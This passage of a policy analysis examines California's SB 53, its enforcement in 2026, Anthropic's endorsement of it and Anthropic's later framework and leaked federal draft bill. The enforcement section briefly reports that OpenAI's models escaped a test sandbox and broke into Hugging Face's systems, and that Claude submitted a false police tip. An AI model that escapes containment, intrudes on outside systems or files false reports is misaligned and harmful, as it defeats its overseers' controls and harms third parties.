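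Anthropic posted a revised policy on 24 March 2026, which it had used internally since February. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP.

It is unclear whether these arrangements also cover breaches of the FCF. SB 53 requires the anonymous channel to accept reports of any violation of the act, including breaches of the FCF. Yet in July 2026 the hub still described the channel as specifically for RSP violations. Some conduct would breach both documents, such as ignoring a safeguard against biological weapons. But the FCF also covers risks that the RSP now omits, such as cyber offence. An employee who saw a breach in one of those areas would not know from the hub alone where to report it anonymously.

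This doesn't show that Anthropic is violating SB 53. One of its other policies may cover breaches of the FCF, and the act requires Anthropic to notify covered employees of these rights, not the public. Anthropic could settle the question by adding a sentence about the FCF to the hub.

### Enforcement since January 2026

As of early December 2026, the Attorney General did not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have been the first public allegation of a breach. Nolan reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

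A more serious event followed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a closed environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report this under SB 53, because the act covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety test. The article overstates the exclusion for tests, which applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer.

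California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said he was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026).

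On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But Bonta's allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies closely match what SB 53 prohibits. Since unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, a breach of SB 53 could become part of the case. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

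In a separate suit, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November over autonomous cyberattacks and other losses of control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes the false police tip that Claude submitted in Philadelphia. The non-profits want a court order to change the companies' conduct. They could not seek SB 53's penalties themselves.

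There is no official account of whistleblowing under SB 53 yet. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the disclosures from covered employees that his office has reviewed, with identifying details removed.

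## Why Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and what it has asked for since

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. It repeated its July argument that a law would make existing disclosures a common standard and stop developers from withdrawing them. It added that competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back on disclosure. Anthropic still preferred a federal law to "a patchwork of state regulations", but it expected AI to keep advancing whether or not Congress acted.

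Anthropic had been less supportive of SB 1047, a broader Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Anthropic proposed amendments to it and then gave it cautious support. In 2025 the company criticised the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" and praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead.

Much of the industry opposed SB 53 too. Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, lobbied against it. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of separate state rules. By the time Anthropic endorsed the bill, legislators had weakened it by cutting the maximum penalty, removing contractors from the whistleblower provisions, and dropping a requirement for independent audits.

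Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore any of those provisions. It worried that the threshold of 10^26 computing operations might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

### What Anthropic gains from the rules

A law that requires what Anthropic already does costs the company little. Anthropic already employed people to write system cards and safety frameworks, while a competitor that published less would have to take on that work. The law also removes a disadvantage of being open. If only one company publishes how often attackers can trick its model, customers see that company's bad results but none from its rivals. Anthropic called this benefit "a level playing field".

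The advantage is probably small, though. Writing these documents costs little compared with training a frontier model, and a rival can comply with a thin framework. Anthropic also gave up the freedom to stop publishing, and it now risks penalties if it breaks its own framework.

Regulatory capture usually means that regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping newcomers out. Whether transparency rules could do this depends largely on which companies they cover. Anthropic has suggested two sets of thresholds, one before SB 53 and one after.

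| | July 2025 proposal | SB 53 | June 2026 framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing operations used in training | No figure | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Financial size | About $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending | More than $500 million in revenue, for the main duties | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research spending |

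The July 2025 proposal would probably have covered a start-up with $200 million in revenue and modest research spending. Such a company is exempt from SB 53's main duties and from the entire June 2026 framework. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing is also exempt from SB 53's main duties, but it would meet either of Anthropic's spending tests.

Between the two proposals, Anthropic raised its revenue threshold fivefold, which exempts more small competitors. The June framework's computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, which fits the company's earlier worry about missing powerful models. But it only affects developers that also meet one of the financial tests.

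### The dispute over regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

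The exemption answers the claim about start-ups well. The point about customers is weaker, because the start-ups that buy access to Claude are mostly not the ones training competing models. Amodei has continued to face the accusation, which he mentioned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) alongside charges of hype and "doomerism".

He returned to it in a long post on X in December 2026. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 published a full translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei wrote that he had read public choice economics, the study of how self-interest shapes government, while working on SB 1047. He concluded that capture was real in some industries, but that the way critics applied the idea to AI regulation made almost no sense.

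A company can also benefit from regulation without shutting anyone out, by helping to write rules it can easily follow to head off stricter ones. This version of the charge fits better with the opposite complaint about SB 53, that it was too weak. ARI, for example, thought it was an inadequate model for federal law.

Amodei denied that Anthropic had settled for a watered-down bill. According to his post, the company had earlier written a stronger draft that contributed to SB 53, but the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral or supportive. Amodei had drawn the same lesson from SB 1047, which he believed never had a chance in its original form.

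The loss of the audit requirement is consistent with this account, although the evidence for the stronger draft is Amodei's own statement. Anthropic's public requests in September 2025 were also modest. It asked for more detailed disclosure but not for outside verification.

### The Advanced AI Framework

By June 2026 Anthropic had changed its position. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because of the speed of AI progress. In an essay published at the same time, Amodei called for mandatory testing that would go further than President Trump's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

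The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes duties covering four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Developers would still publish safety frameworks and system cards, along with a risk report at least every six months on the models they sell and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. An outsider reading the public version of the report should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information.

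An independent evaluator would then check the report. The developer would give the evaluator the unredacted text, access to its most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. The evaluator would state in a published review whether the reasoning was sound, whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer fairly freely. Developers would have to start using evaluators within six months of the law's enactment.

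Anthropic recognised that companies might choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, particularly when the stakes were high. It also suggested funding evaluators through the government or a common industry fund, so that they would not depend on the companies they examined.

The framework would close some of SB 53's gaps. It would give contractors whistleblower protection, scale penalties with a company's global revenue, and require developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. But Anthropic moved towards SB 53 on redactions by accepting trade secrets as a reason to withhold information.

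Anthropic offered several options for blocking dangerous models. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the outside evaluation was inadequate, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse of this power, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for these remedies.

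Anthropic also said that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it wanted only state rules on the specific functions that the federal law takes over to be displaced, and any ambiguity resolved in the states' favour.

President Trump had already ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, in December 2025. Six months later, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that states were passing more such laws and that the White House had given no sign of having sued. Congress had not passed a comparable federal law, so preempting the state laws could have removed the main binding rules on catastrophic risk.

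### The leaked federal draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026) and called those proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

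*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) show where the draft departed from the June text.

| Matter | June 2026 framework | October 2026 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Must certify their independence; government sets standards and explores licensing | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; no standards or licences |
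| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court, without deference to Commerce or the evaluators |
| State law | Stays in force unless federal law matches the framework's strongest measures | Gives way on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
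| Later changes | An agency reviews who is covered each year and may have wider rule-making powers | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

Under the draft, the danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

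Going to court was already one of the options in June. The draft's requirement of an imminent risk was a larger change. In June, Anthropic had mentioned imminent risks as a reason for faster, provisional measures, while the draft allowed a model to be blocked only if the risk was imminent. If an evaluator found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but nobody was known to be trying, that finding could be enough for the agency to act under the June text. The draft would let the developer argue that the risk was not imminent.

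The draft takes its 50-casualty threshold from California's SB 53, where it determines which risks a developer has to assess and write about. Because the draft instead uses the threshold to determine what the government has to prove before it can stop a release, the same number gives the public less protection.

### The FRONTIER Act and the critics

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Like the draft, the bill would require outside evaluators, but with standards and licensing, according to Hashim. The bill would also displace mostly the same state laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

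FRONTIER's preemption also had opponents. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing any preemption of state AI laws and singling out the representatives' earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

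Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft's rule on payment would not prevent this, because a developer could pay the same fee whatever the result and then hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Anthropic had warned of this problem in June.

Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft required the court to consider the harm a blocking order would cause to the developer, its users and the public, but did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge might do so anyway, since Commerce would be presenting evidence of that harm, but the wording still favoured the developer. Calvin also thought the draft probably made it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model than it was under existing law.

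Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state rules should at least create a federal regime that can evolve. Anthropic had also asked for the ability to update rules when it endorsed SB 53. Under the draft, stronger rules on frontier AI would have needed another act of Congress.

Hashim found that the draft improved on FRONTIER in its provisions on company security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research, but he thought that business interests had won out over safety. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, objected to an AI company trying to write its own laws at all.

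Anthropic also had recent experience of a government using loosely defined powers. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. That is an understandable reason to want a court involved, but it does not explain why the court should give no weight to an independent evaluator's findings.

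### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded within days. He said the company had put ideas from its June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

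He conceded most on preemption, where he called the wording "not precise enough". Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He pointed out that the draft already preserved state whistleblower laws and common-law liability. But he said some members of Congress would not support a bill that left state or federal regulation unconstrained, so Anthropic had to address preemption in some form.

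Cimino defended the use of courts, saying the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse. He accepted that the standard of proof should not be so high that the government could never use that power. He said it was probably time to re-evaluate the casualty threshold.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing the case in court, since some mistakes with frontier AI could be irreversible. He took the danger of political abuse seriously but thought Anthropic was putting its business first. The June framework already contained a possible compromise, in which an agency could impose an emergency measure that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

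Amodei's December post admitted more fault than Cimino's reply. He took responsibility for the company packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and for the text's overly broad preemption provisions. He said he had not read the draft himself because Anthropic was not making a serious push to pass it, whereas he had spent hours a day for several weeks on the text of SB 1047.

Amodei's description of the draft as less than a first attempt at a full law is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October, which presented the draft's policies as ones that Congress should act on. Both could be true if Anthropic wanted the ideas enacted but not that exact text. Amodei also maintained that the company had always advocated what it set out in its public frameworks. The draft's preemption clause, which he admitted was too broad, is an exception, as are its imminence test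 and its lack of a power to update the rules.

His more interesting defence of the courts was that an agency may become stricter in practice if it must justify its decisions to a judge. If it can block models at will, he argued, it may never have to develop a rigorous process and so may approve too much. This is plausible, but it supports judicial review in general rather than the particular standard in the draft.

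Amodei also wrote that SB 53 had made it possible to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic had played a key role in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. Other reports support parts of this account. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill, which requires outside audits, before the legislature passed it. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic was at odds with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to require independent evaluations every four months. That dispute suggests that Anthropic supports some rules its competitors oppose.

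By then, Amodei (2026) had already called for stronger federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies with access like an employee's, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that any federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The October draft would have done nearly the opposite to state disclosure and evaluation laws.

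The essay appeared as Democrats prepared to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei said in his December post that he was unsure whether Anthropic would draft another bill, but that it would judge state and federal bills by how closely they matched his principles, and support them or propose amendments.
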